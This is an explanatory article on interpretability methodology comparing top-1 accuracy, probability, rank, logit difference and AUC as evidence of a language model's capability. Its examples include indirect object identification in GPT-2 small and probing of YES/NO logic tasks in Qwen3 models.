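# Top-1 accuracy, probability, rank and logit difference as evidence that a language model has a capability

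## Which scores are used to check a task before looking for its circuit?

A language model is a program that takes in text and gives a score to every token that could come next. Tokens are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. They usually include the space before a word, so " Mary" is a single token. To write a longer passage, the model picks a token, adds it to the text and runs again. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a model's neural network arrives at its scores, often by looking for circuits. A circuit is the subset of a model's components that carries out a given behaviour. These components are most often attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and multilayer perceptrons, which process information at a single position.

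A well-known example is indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with " Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) traced this behaviour in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, to a circuit of 26 attention heads. It also measured how well the model does the task. A capability check is a test of this kind, run on a stated set of prompts before any circuit analysis. Several scores can be used for it, and the same output can count as a success under one score but a failure under another.

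### Why the check comes first

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the workflow that earlier circuit studies shared. Researchers observe a behaviour in the network, build a dataset that reproduces it, and choose a performance metric. They then decide what counts as a component, and remove as many components and connections as they can while preserving performance on that metric. *MechRL* (2026) uses a reinforcement-learning agent for the removal step, but it also starts with a behaviour that the model exhibits.

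Researchers check the task first because the later steps all measure changes in a score. Activation patching, the main tool, replaces an internal activation (the numbers that one component outputs) with the activation from a run on another prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which the researcher runs a model on "The Colosseum is in", overwrites some activations with those from "The Louvre is in", and measures how much the scores of "Rome" and "Paris" change. The model has to favour "Rome" before the patch, because otherwise there is no preference for the patch to disrupt.

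The same difficulty arises when researchers judge a finished circuit. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) searched for the smallest circuit that reached at least 80% of the full model's performance. When the full model scores close to zero, so does 80% of its score, and a handful of irrelevant components could reach that threshold by luck. They studied the Pythia models, whose developers published snapshots from all stages of training. They examined the models' task behaviour first, arguing that nobody can understand how a model does a task without understanding its behaviour on that task. They described circuits from early snapshots, where the models did the tasks poorly, as "generally not meaningful".

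In *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*, Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer a trigger tag with a repeated hateful sentence, then looked for the components responsible. They formally require the intact model to show the trained behaviour on at least a fixed fraction of the prompts before they test any candidate circuit. If it doesn't, they reach no verdict.

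The rule "no behaviour, no mechanism" applies to the task as a whole, not to each prompt, because a model that gives a wrong answer has still computed that answer somehow. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) recommends splitting prompts into those the full model gets right and those it gets wrong, then testing whether the circuit reproduces the model's choice on both, including the same wrong answers. Researchers who discard every failed prompt can't run the second half of this test.

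### The scores and their formulas

The model's raw output is one number per token in the vocabulary, the logit. Write $z_t$ for the logit of token $t$. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_v e^{z_v}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Under greedy decoding the program always emits the token with the highest logit; under sampling it draws a token at random according to the probabilities.

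Let $c$ be the correct answer and $w$ a contrast answer, which is a wrong answer the researcher picked for comparison. The usual scores are as follows.

| Score | On one prompt | Over a set of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 accuracy | 1 if $z_c > z_v$ for every other token $v$, otherwise 0 | share of prompts that score 1 |
| Probability | $p_c = e^{z_c}/Z$ | mean |
| Log-probability | $\log p_c = z_c - \log Z$ | mean |
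| Rank | 1 + the number of tokens with a logit above $z_c$ | mean or median |
| Logit difference | $z_c - z_w$ | mean |
| Pairwise accuracy | 1 if $z_c > z_w$, otherwise 0 | share of prompts that score 1 |

Top-1 accuracy, rank and pairwise accuracy are thresholded scores, which change only when one token overtakes another. Probability, log-probability and logit difference are continuous, so they reflect even small changes in the relevant logits. Circuit researchers have used several of these scores. In their list of earlier tasks, Conmy and colleagues give logit difference for the indirect object task and negative log-probability for a task on repeated word patterns. In a third task, GPT-2 small must complete a range of years with a later year. The score there is a difference of probabilities, because many completions are right and many are wrong.

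The logit difference needs a short derivation, since its meaning is not obvious from the formula. Subtract the log-probability of the contrast answer from that of the right answer, and the term $\log Z$ drops out:

$$\log p_c - \log p_w = (z_c - \log Z) - (z_w - \log Z) = z_c - z_w$$

So the logit difference is the logarithm of the ratio $p_c/p_w$, and it doesn't depend on the logits of any other tokens. If the difference is 0, the two answers are equally probable. If it is 1, the right answer is $e \approx 2.7$ times as probable as the wrong one, and if it is 4, about 55 times as probable. If the model could output only these two tokens, the right one would have probability $1/(1+e^{-(z_c-z_w)})$.

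Adding a constant $k$ to every logit changes none of the scores in the table. In the probability, each $e^{z_t}$ becomes $e^k e^{z_t}$, and the factor $e^k$ cancels between the numerator and $Z$. In the logit difference, $(z_c + k) - (z_w + k)$, the constant also cancels. A single logit, however, increases by $k$. Heimersheim and Nanda call it a somewhat unprincipled metric for this reason, although they find that it tends to work in practice.

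A mean logit difference is a mean of logarithms, so a few prompts with very large differences can make it large even when others are below zero. Pairwise accuracy has the opposite weakness because it counts a difference of 0.01 the same as a difference of 10. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) uses the sign of the logit difference to keep only test items that the model classifies correctly, but acknowledges that a cut-off at zero is permissive because it includes cases where the model is highly uncertain. It proposes requiring a difference larger than some positive margin instead.

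### Four tokens, worked through

In this example, a prompt mentions John and Mary and ends with "John gave the keys to". The right answer is " Mary" and the contrast answer is " John". Four tokens have the invented logits below, and all other tokens have negligible probability.

| Token | Logit | Probability | Rank | Logit difference from " John" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| " the" | 12 | 84.2% | 1 | 6 |
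| " Mary" | 10 | 11.4% | 2 | 4 |
| " her" | 9 | 4.2% | 3 | 3 |
| " John" | 6 | 0.2% | 4 | 0 |

Subtracting 12 from every logit doesn't change the probabilities and makes them easier to compute by hand. The exponentials are then 1, 0.1353, 0.0498 and 0.0025, which add up to 1.1876, so the second probability is 0.1353 / 1.1876 = 0.114.

The model fails this prompt on top-1 accuracy, since greedy decoding emits " the", but passes on pairwise accuracy, since " Mary" is about 55 times as probable as " John". The rank of 2 looks like a near miss, and the probability of 11.4% looks low, though it may be reasonable for one word out of a whole vocabulary. It is also hard to call " the" a mistake, because "John gave the keys to the porter" is good English, and a model can track who gave what to whom and still rank an article first.

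Two changes to the logits show what each score responds to. If the logit of " the" drops from 12 to 8 and the others stay the same, " Mary" rises to a probability of 65.7% and passes top-1, but its logit difference from " John" is still 4. If instead " the" stays at 12 and " John" rises from 6 to 9.5, the logit difference falls from 4 to 0.5, while the probability of " Mary" only falls from 11.4% to 10.7% and its rank stays at 2. A researcher looking only at the probability in this second case would hardly notice that the model had almost stopped distinguishing the two names.

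### A prompt test in practice

TransformerLens, a software library for this kind of research, has a function, test_prompt, that prints rank, logit and probability together with the ten highest-scoring tokens. The library's *Exploratory Analysis Demo* runs it on GPT-2 small right after loading the model, to "verify that the model can actually do the task", using a prompt that ends "John gave a bottle of milk to". The library's documentation page *transformer_lens.utils module* has another example, which tests a very small model, tiny-stories-1M, on "Why did the elephant cross the", with " road" as the expected answer.

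| | GPT-2 small, " Mary" | tiny-stories-1M, " road" |
|---|---|---|
| Rank as printed | 0 | 2 |
| Rank counted from 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Logit | 18.09 | 14.24 |
| Probability | 70.07% | 3.51% |
| Highest token | " Mary", 70.07% | " ground", 4.59% |

The function counts ranks from 0, so its "rank 0" is first place. Heimersheim and Nanda also write the top-1 condition as a rank equal to 0.

When the contrast answer is among the top ten, readers can calculate the logit difference from the function's output, which doesn't include it directly. GPT-2 small gives " John" a logit of 15.35 and a probability of 4.54%. The logit difference is 18.09 − 15.35 = 2.74, which matches the natural logarithm of 70.07/4.54, consistent with the derivation.

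In the elephant example, " road" fails top-1 by only 0.27 logits. The small model spreads its probability over many nouns, and the ten highest tokens together hold just 28% of it. The token " road" passes a logit-difference test against " park", which ranks tenth, with a difference of +0.78, but fails against " ground", with a difference of −0.27.

A single prompt is weak evidence. According to the notebook, a careful researcher would run a range of prompts and take the average, and it then uses eight. Their logit differences range from 1.72 to 5.77, with a mean of about 3.55. The notebook rounds the mean to 3.5 and gives this as a 33 times higher probability for the right name, though the ratio on individual prompts ranges from about 6 to about 320. The leading space also matters, because "road" and " road" are different tokens and a check that scores the wrong one will show a failure that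 has nothing to do with the model. test_prompt adds the space by default.

### What follows from what

Some of these scores constrain one another and some do not. The proofs are short. They leave ties aside.

If the right token has a probability above one half, it must rank first, because all the other tokens together have less than half. But a token can also rank first with a very low probability, as long as every other token's probability is lower. For example, tiny-stories-1M would have passed top-1 at 4.59% if the documentation's expected answer had been " ground". The highest probability only has to be at least the average, which is 0.002% in a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

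The correct token's rank limits how high its probability $p_c$ can be. If its rank is $r$, the $r - 1$ tokens above it each have a probability of at least $p_c$, so the top $r$ tokens have a total probability of at least $r \cdot p_c$. That total cannot exceed 1, so $p_c \le 1/r$. A second-ranked token has a probability of at most 50%, and a tenth-ranked token at most 10%. Rank sets no comparable minimum below first place. If the top token has nearly all the probability, the second-ranked token may have a probability of only one in a million.

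If the correct answer is the top-1 token, it also has a positive logit difference from every other token. Top-1 accuracy on a set of prompts therefore cannot exceed pairwise accuracy on the same prompts, whatever contrast answer the researcher picks. A model with 60% top-1 accuracy has at least 60% pairwise accuracy and may well have 100%.

A positive logit difference against one token implies almost nothing about rank. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, if the right answer has a logit of 1, the contrast answer 0, and every other token 5, the difference is positive but the right answer ranks 49,999th. The positive difference rules out only last place. A negative difference is much more informative, because a single token above the right one excludes both top-1 and a probability over one half. The pairwise test can therefore refute, but not establish, the claim that the model emits the answer.

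### Four things that "has the capability" may mean

These gaps matter more because people use "capability" to make at least four different claims, and it is easy to test one and report another.

The simplest check is whether the model outputs the right answer. Top-1 accuracy measures this for one-token answers under greedy decoding. For longer answers, greedy decoding chooses the most probable token at each step, but the resulting answer may not be the most probable one overall. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) tested three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 factual questions, and greedy decoding got 21.2% of them right on average. The paper also sampled 1,000 more answers per question. Choosing the sampled answer that the model rated most probable raised accuracy slightly, to 22.3%.

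For the weaker claim that the model would sometimes produce the answer if sampled, the natural score is the answer's probability, together with the number of attempts. An answer with probability $p$ has a $1 - (1-p)^n$ chance of appearing at least once in $n$ independent draws, so " Mary" in the four-token example, at 11.4%, has a 70% chance of appearing in ten draws. Many programs divide the logits by a temperature before the softmax, which changes the probabilities but not the ranks. At a temperature of 0.5, the chance of " Mary" on a single draw falls to 1.8%. Gekhman and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1 and found a correct answer among the 1,000 samples for about 44% of the questions, twice as many as greedy decoding had answered. They point out that some of these correct answers may be lucky guesses.

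The second claim is that the model ranks the right answer above a particular wrong one, which logit difference and pairwise accuracy measure. This can be true even when the first claim is false for reasons unrelated to the task. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) connects this with a distinction from linguistics and cognitive science between competence, the underlying capacity, and performance, its expression on one occasion. According to the paper, a model without instruction training may be unable to answer a false-belief test in the required format but still show the relevant competence in the probabilities it gives to alternative completions. Researchers can test whether a ranking carries over into the text a model writes. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) compared the sign of a logit difference between refusing and complying words with what models actually wrote, and the two agreed on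 94–100% of harmful prompts across three model families. This result supports using the logit difference as a shortcut for refusals, but it is little evidence about tasks where the next word may be an article or a pronoun instead of the answer.

Gekhman and colleagues extend the comparison from one wrong answer to many. They define knowledge of a fact as the fraction of correct-incorrect answer pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. This measure is related to the AUC, the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. When asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus, Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012, apparently because B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. "Volvo" still ranked above the other three wrong answers, "BMW Group", "Stellantis" and "BMW engines". The fuller correct answer, "Volvo Buses", ranked above none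 of the four, so the model's probabilities ordered 3 of the 8 pairs correctly.

The last claim is that the model holds the information internally, whether or not the output shows it. The scores in the table can't test this because they are all computed from the final logits. Gekhman and colleagues trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to predict from the model's hidden states whether a proposed answer is correct. On the Volvo question, the probe ranked all 8 pairs correctly, although the model never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 samples. For 7.2% of all questions, the probe ranked every correct answer above every incorrect one, while the model gave the reference answer a probability below 1% and produced no correct answer in 1,000 samples.

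That is striking, but it is the least useful of the four claims for a circuit study. The probe is a separate classifier trained on about 2,000 other questions. Its success shows that the information can be read out of the hidden states, not that the model uses it to choose the next token. Tigges and colleagues likewise object that probing in general can pick up features the model never uses. A circuit is supposed to explain how the model produces its output, so if the output does not show the behaviour by any of the scores above, there is no behaviour for a circuit to explain, even if the probe succeeds.

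## Can one model pass one check and fail another on the same task?

A model can pass one check and fail another on the same task, as GPT-2 small does on indirect object identification. In three studies, it ranks the right name above the wrong one on at least 99% of prompts. But its accuracy is about 91% in one of those studies and 79.7% in a fourth, and its average probability for the right name is only 49%.

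### The original prompts

Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 templates. A typical one is "After [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE], [B] gave a [OBJECT] to", where the right answer is A, the indirect object, and the wrong answer is B, the subject. They filled the slots at random from 100 English first names and a short list of common places and objects, all one token long. Two of the templates describe a long argument instead of a gift and end with "[B] said to". They also used each template with the first two names swapped, so the right name comes first in some prompts (called ABBA, after the order of names in the full sentence) and second in others (BABA).

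"Interpretability in the Wild" reports GPT-2 small's logit difference between two names and its probability for the right one. Over 100,000 examples, the mean logit difference was 3.56, the right name scored above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the mean probability of the right name was 49%.

The first two figures look close to perfect and the third looks like a coin toss. To see how they fit together, take a prompt where the logit difference is exactly 3.56. The right name is then $e^{3.56} \approx 35$ times as probable as the wrong one, and its share of the probability that the two names hold between them is

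$$\frac{p_c}{p_c + p_w} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-3.56}} \approx 0.97$$

If the right name has a probability of 49% on this prompt, the wrong name has 1/35 of that, or 1.4%, and the rest of the vocabulary has the other 49.6%. The right name then has 97% of the two names' combined probability but 49% of the total. Even with that 97% share, both names can be improbable if the model gives most of the probability to some other kind of word.

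The TransformerLens notebook gives an idea of what the other words are. On its first prompt, " the" came second after " Mary", with a probability of 4.67%, just ahead of " John", " them", " his" and " her". The notebook uses the logit difference because choosing between an article, a pronoun and a name is a separate part of the task, and comparing two names removes that part from the score.

The 97% is the two-name share at the average logit difference, not the average share across prompts. The share levels off as the difference grows, so prompts below the mean difference lower the average share more than prompts above it raise it. For example, two prompts with logit differences of 5.56 and 1.56 have a mean difference of 3.56, but their shares are 99.6% and 82.6%, which average 91%.

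None of these figures is a top-1 accuracy, and a mean probability of 49% is compatible with very different accuracies. If a model gives the right name 49% on every prompt and spreads the rest thinly over other tokens, it is always right under greedy decoding. If it gives the right name 49% and " the" 50% on every prompt, it is never right. If it gives the right name 97% on half the prompts and 1% on the other half, it is right about half the time.

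### Both checks on the same prompts

A fair comparison of two scores needs the same model and the same prompts, as in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024). It uses fewer templates than Wang and colleagues but more words (216 names, 144 objects and 75 places), half of which were kept for testing. On the test prompts, GPT-2 small had an accuracy of about 91% and a mean logit difference of about 3.3, and it scored the right name above the wrong one in about 99% of examples.

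Every top-1 success is also a pairwise success, so the 91% of prompts that pass on accuracy are among the 99% that pass the pairwise check. On about 8% of prompts, the model ranked the right name above the wrong one but ranked a third token above both. The paper warns about this possibility when it introduces the logit difference. The model ranked the wrong name above the right one on only about 1% of prompts, so it ordered the two names correctly in roughly eight out of nine top-1 failures.

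The 8-point gap is modest, but a researcher who required 95% accuracy before starting a circuit analysis would accept this task based on pairwise accuracy and reject it based on top-1 accuracy.

Some circuit studies run only the pairwise check. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) confirms the behaviour on prompts built from its own pool of 16 names, 7 places and 7 objects. The mean logit difference is +3.73, and the right name is ahead on 100% of the prompts "at our sample size". If the true rate is the 99.3% that Wang and colleagues report, a batch of 100 prompts has about an even chance of containing no failures, so the two results do not conflict.

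### The prompts about keys

In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) were looking for internal features that accompany failure, so they needed a task that GPT-2 small fails fairly often. They generated 300 prompts from four templates, 29 first names, eight locations and eight objects (a drink, the keys, a book, the ball, the gift, a card, the bag and the flowers).

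For each prompt, they decoded three tokens greedily and kept the first alphanumeric one. They counted the trial as a success only if this token exactly matched the name of the indirect object. This rule is slightly more lenient than top-1 accuracy because it would skip an opening quotation mark before the name. Any other first word, such as " the" or " her", counts as a failure, just as the subject's name does.

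The model got 239 of the 300 prompts right (79.7%). It failed 42 of the 45 prompts about "the keys" (93.3%) and 19 of the other 255 (7.5%). For each of the other seven objects, the failure rate was between 0% and 16.2%. Without the keys prompts, the accuracy is 92.5%, close to the 91% in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, which used different prompts.

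Moghadasi and Ghaderi then generated the prompts with five random seeds, including the original. Overall accuracy ranged from 79.7% to 85.7%, and the failure rate on keys prompts ranged from 75.0% to 93.3%. The original run had the lowest accuracy and the highest keys failure rate, so the five-run mean of 85.2% is a better estimate of the keys effect than 93.3%. Each run had only about 40 keys prompts, so chance alone would produce most of the variation in that rate. The effect appeared in every run and is too large to be due to chance.

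What did GPT-2 small output on the prompts it failed? The paper doesn't report the words, and it doesn't report logit differences either. The authors' first explanation assumed that the model gave the wrong name. They had used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's activations as a long list of features of which only a few are active at once. The feature most strongly associated with failure had the label "cryptographic keys", and they supposed that it was disrupting the choice of name. They abandoned this account after three controls:

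- Removing the feature left the model with 2 correct answers on the 45 keys prompts, where it had 3 before.
- On the other four seeds, a different feature had the strongest association with failure.
- A classifier that used the raw activations predicted failure as well as one that used the top 100 features, with an AUC of 0.929 against 0.927.

These controls test which feature is responsible. They leave open what kind of failure there was to explain.

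A simpler explanation, which the audit does not test, is that GPT-2 small continued most of these prompts with " the". "The keys" is the only one of the eight objects that commonly takes a "to" of its own, as in "the keys to the car", so " the" is a much more natural continuation after "John gave the keys to" than after "John gave a drink to". If the model did output " the" on most of these prompts, it would fail them under greedy decoding even if it ranked " Mary" far above " John" on all 45. In that case it would not have confused the names, so there would have been no reason to search for a feature that confuses them.

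This is a guess, and the published figures can't distinguish it from a real confusion of names. It would be easy to check, because the model's greedy outputs and the code are public and computing 45 logit differences takes very little time. Mostly positive differences would mean that the model still tracks who gave the keys to whom, and mostly negative ones would mean that it doesn't.

The audit also describes its 79.7% as within the range that Wang and colleagues reported, but they reported no such range. They measured the model's performance by logit difference and probability, neither of which is an accuracy. The 79.7% does lie between their 49% and their 99.3%, but those two figures measure different quantities.

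Readers also cannot attribute the gap between 99.3% and 79.7% to the score alone, because the two studies used different prompts. Moghadasi and Ghaderi write that their objects come from the original item lists, but in the published templates the object is a single token after "a", and "a keys" is ungrammatical. The figures from the four studies follow.

| Study | Mean logit difference | Right name above wrong | Mean probability | Accuracy |
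|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 3.56 | 99.3% | 49% | – |
| *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* | about 3.3 | about 99% | – | about 91% |
| *From Correlation to Cause* | 3.73 | 100% | – | – |
| Moghadasi and Ghaderi | – | – | – | 79.7% |

### What an average can hide

Most of the figures above are averages over a set of prompts, and a model can have a good average while failing on most of the prompts. Suppose a model has a logit difference of −1 on nine prompts and +20 on the tenth. The mean is (−9 + 20)/10 = +1.1, which slightly favors the correct answer, but the model prefers the wrong answer on nine of the ten prompts, so its pairwise accuracy is 10%. Conversely, nine prompts at +0.1 and one at −20 give a mean of about −1.9 and a pairwise accuracy of 90%.

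Wang and colleagues produced a less extreme case on purpose. The circuit they had found works by detecting which name occurs twice, so they wrote prompts in which both names occur twice. For example, they inserted the sentence "Mary had a good day" between the trip to the store and John's gift. As a control, they used the same prompts but had the inserted sentence name John, the subject, instead of Mary.

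| Prompts | Mean logit difference | Mean probability of right name | Wrong name ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| Extra mention of the subject | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| Extra mention of the indirect object | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

In the last row, the model prefers the wrong name on almost a quarter of the prompts, but a researcher who saw only the mean logit difference of +1.23 would probably conclude that it does the task. The invented example had nearly the same mean, +1.1, with the wrong answer ahead on 90% of the prompts. In the middle row, the probability of the right name rose by 10 points while the logit difference hardly changed. Most of that gain must have come from words other than the two names, since the wrong name had very little probability to lose.

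The spread of the logit differences helps show whether the mean is typical. *Some lessons learned from studying indirect object*, a companion post to the original paper, reports a standard deviation of about 40%. The team had no good hypotheses to explain the variation. If the figure means 40% of the mean, the standard deviation is about 1.4 logits, and zero is 2.5 standard deviations below the mean. If the differences also follow a bell curve, about 0.6% of prompts should fall below zero. The measured share was 0.7%, so the mean and spread together describe the results on the original prompts fairly well.

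The mean and standard deviation don't always show how many prompts go the wrong way. The nine-to-one example has a standard deviation of 6.3, and the same calculation predicts that 43% of its prompts have a logit difference below zero, but 90% do. A very large standard deviation is a sign that the mean is unreliable, but readers need a count to know how many prompts go the wrong way.

A comment under the companion post contains a real case with a large spread. One of the paper's authors tested the proposed circuit by causal scrubbing, which replaces the activations a hypothesis treats as irrelevant with activations from other inputs. The mean logit difference fell to 1.854, about half of the original, with a standard deviation of 2.127. If the logit differences were normally distributed, the wrong name would be ahead about 19% of the time, compared with under 1% for the intact model.

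Averaging can also cancel out a bias that still lowers pairwise accuracy. According to the TransformerLens notebook, one of the last steps in GPT-2 small's computation raises the logit of " John" by 1 relative to " Mary", whatever the prompt. The notebook runs each sentence twice, with the names' roles swapped, so that the bias helps once and hurts once. If the right name's logit would be 0.5 higher in both prompts without the bias, the differences with it would be 1.5 and −0.5. The mean would still be 0.5, but pairwise accuracy would be only 50%, because the wrong name would have the higher logit in one of the two prompts.

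The mean logit difference across the notebook's eight prompts is 3.55, but it varies with name order. It is 2.56 when the correct name comes first in the sentence and 4.55 when it comes second. In all four pairs, the logit difference is larger when the correct name comes second. Eight prompts are too few to establish an effect of order, and preferences for particular names could account for some of the difference, but the split is easy to report and suggests what to test next.

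It is hard to know in advance which split will matter. In the keys audit, no template's accuracy differed from the overall rate by more than 4 percentage points, so a breakdown by template would have looked reassuring. Only the breakdown by object revealed the problem. An author's reply under the original circuit paper's companion post had already raised this possibility. It said that the results had always been averaged over the full set of prompts, and that the object could affect what the model expects. For example, someone might give a bone to "a dog", whereas a kiss more plausibly goes to a person with a name.

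A very high pairwise accuracy limits how badly the model can do on any large group of prompts. If the 15 templates supplied equal shares of the 100,000 examples, and the wrong name scored higher than the right one on 0.7% of them, then it did so on at most 10.5% of the prompts from any single template, even if all the failures came from that template. The 49% mean probability sets no comparable limit, since the right name could have a probability near zero on every prompt from one template.

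Moghadasi and Ghaderi recommend either reporting results separately for each object or leaving out objects whose names have another common meaning. Reporting them separately is safer. Leaving out the keys prompts raises the accuracy in their audit from 79.7% to 92.5% with no change in the model, and a reader who sees only the higher figure would not know about the lower one.

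## When do top-1 accuracy and rank miss an ability that is partly there?

GPT-2 small can get a prompt about Mary and John wrong because it ranks a third word above both names. A thresholded score can also miss an ability when the model only ever chooses between two answers.

Suppose a model must answer YES or NO to whether a conclusion follows from some premises, and half of the conclusions are valid. The margin is the logit of YES minus the logit of NO, and it is 4 on every valid item and 2 on every invalid one. Because both values are positive, greedy decoding always outputs YES, and accuracy is 50%, which is chance. But the margin is higher on every valid item than on every invalid one, so its AUC is 1.0. Subtracting 3 from every margin changes the two values to +1 and −1, which makes every answer correct.

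Pairwise accuracy doesn't help here, because half the prompts still fail. The right answer is YES on valid items and NO on invalid ones, so the logit difference between right and wrong answers is +4 on valid items and −2 on invalid ones. The mean logit difference, (4 − 2)/2 = +1, is more useful because a constant preference for YES cancels out of it, as GPT-2 small's bias towards " John" does in the paired prompts. A positive mean on a balanced set therefore shows that the average margin of YES over NO is higher on valid items. It doesn't show how often a valid item has a higher margin than an invalid one, which the AUC measures.

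### A model that always answers YES

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found a real model that behaves much like this. They wrote 30 proof structures of 8 to 16 steps in 20 topics each, making 600 arguments. Each argument supplied one trial with its true conclusion and one with a foil, a false conclusion that differs from the true one by a single change in meaning. Most foils (527 of 600) flip a statement between positive and negative. Others swap two things. For example, one foil says that the module builds and the application passes its tests, when in fact the application builds and the module passes its tests. Each prompt required a one-word answer, YES or NO.

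Qwen3-0.6B, an open model with 0.6 billion parameters, output YES on all 1,200 trials, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. But its margin had an AUC of 0.887. A linear probe on the hidden states, tested each time on a proof structure absent from the probe's training data, reached an AUC of 0.964.

The margin was positive on every trial, and its mean was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Villuri and colleagues then fitted a single new cut-off for the margin on 29 of the structures and applied it to the thirtieth, repeating this for each structure. The cut-off was about 2.93, so an answer counts as YES only when YES is about 19 times as probable as NO. Accuracy rose to 81.0%. Putting the cut-off at the median margin gave the same accuracy without any labelled answers, though it requires knowing that half of the conclusions are valid. Shifting every margin by a constant can't move a valid item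 above an invalid one, so the ordering that makes 81% possible was already in the model's logits.

### How an offset lowers accuracy

An AUC of 0.887 and an accuracy of 81% measure different things, but a simple model connects them. Suppose the margins on valid items follow a bell curve with mean $\mu + \delta/2$, those on invalid items follow one with mean $\mu - \delta/2$, and both have standard deviation $s$. Here $\delta$ is the separation between the two groups and $\mu$ is the offset, the distance from the midpoint between them to the cut-off at zero. If $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$, then

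$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{s\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad \text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta/2+\mu}{s}\right) + \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta/2-\mu}{s}\right)\right]$$

The offset $\mu$ affects the accuracy but not the AUC. Accuracy is highest when $\mu$ is zero and falls towards 50% as $\mu$ moves away from zero in either direction.

Villuri and colleagues measured a separation of $\delta/s = 1.72$ for the 0.6B model. From that value, the formulas predict an AUC of 0.888 and a best accuracy of 80.5%, compared with the measured 0.887 and 81.0%. The formulas also give the accuracy at other offsets, where the offset is measured in standard deviations of all the margins taken together.

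| Offset | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.5% | 0.888 |
| 0.5 | 75.8% | 0.888 |
| 1 | 65.4% | 0.888 |
| 2 | 51.9% | 0.888 |
| 4.6 | 50.0% | 0.888 |

The fit is worse for the 4B model. If its margins formed two bell curves of equal width, its separation of 3.74 would give an AUC of 0.996 and a best accuracy of 96.9%. The measured values are 0.979 and 92.7%.

The table suggests that an offset of two standard deviations is enough to hide an ability almost completely, and the paper's larger experiment supports this. The experiment used five models from three families and varied the phrasing of the question, the pair of answer labels and the order of the options. In the 90 configurations whose labels were meaningful words, accuracy fell steadily as the offset grew, with a rank correlation of −0.93. Beyond about two standard deviations, accuracy was at chance, however good the model was.

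A curve like this must appear whenever the ranking is fixed and the cut-off moves, so the correlation alone proves little. The near-constancy of the rankings is more informative. Within each model, the AUC varied two to eight times less than accuracy did. Fitting a cut-off for each configuration reduced the standard deviation of the 4B model's accuracy across prompts from 10.7 percentage points to 2.2. But the cut-off doesn't transfer well between phrasings. When Villuri and colleagues applied one phrasing's cut-off to another whose offset differed by two standard deviations, accuracy was only 63–75%.

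Adding worked examples to the prompt had much the same effect as fitting the cut-off. With four examples, the 0.6B model's accuracy rose from 50% to 81.9%, while its AUC barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.893. The offset fell from 4.64 standard deviations to 0.01. A researcher who saw only the accuracy might conclude that the model had learned logic from the four examples, when they had mostly made it more likely to answer NO. They did reorder some items, since the margins with and without examples had a rank correlation of 0.79. Letting the model write out its reasoning before answering raised accuracy to 90.2%, more than any cut-off on the original margins could give, so the written reasoning must have improved the ranking itself.

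The 8B model failed for another reason, which is that 113 of its 1,200 free-text replies contained neither YES nor NO. This lowered its accuracy to 84.8%, below the 4B model's 93.2%. It got 93.7% of the other replies right, and 94.3% of all trials when the researchers compared only the logits of the two answers. This comparison, called pairwise accuracy, therefore shows an ability that free-text accuracy understates. It shows no such ability in the 0.6B model, because that model's logit for YES is higher than its logit for NO on every trial.

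### Three explanations for the same 50%

When a model's answers carry no information, Villuri and colleagues use two further measurements to find out why.

| Regime | Margin AUC | Probe AUC | What could recover the right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | high | high | a new cut-off |
| Concealed | near 0.5 | high | access to the hidden states |
| Absent | low | low | neither |

The regimes have no numerical borders, and real cases can fall between them. The 0.6B model on the logic task is mostly miscalibrated, but its probe AUC is 0.076 above its margin AUC, so a small part of the signal is concealed from anyone who sees only the logits. The gap shrinks to 0.010 in the 4B model and 0.008 in the 8B.

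A maze task tested whether the method would also report a missing ability. An ant starts at the origin of a grid and makes a series of moves, such as three units left and then two up. The model must say whether the ant ends at a given position. Every false position is the true end of another path, so the model can't tell that it is false from the position alone. The 0.6B model again answered YES every time.

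| Task, Qwen3-0.6B | Accuracy | Margin AUC | Probe AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 50% | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| Maze, 2–3 moves | 50% | 0.587 | 0.704 |
| Maze, 4–6 moves | 50% | 0.538 | 0.581 |

Reporting only accuracy would make the three rows look the same. On the long paths, a new cut-off or a probe would recover almost nothing. Even so, "absent" may be too strong a word, and the paper's abstract uses "undetected". The probes were linear and read one layer at one position, so a more complex classifier might find something. A prompt that let the model work through the moves in writing might too.

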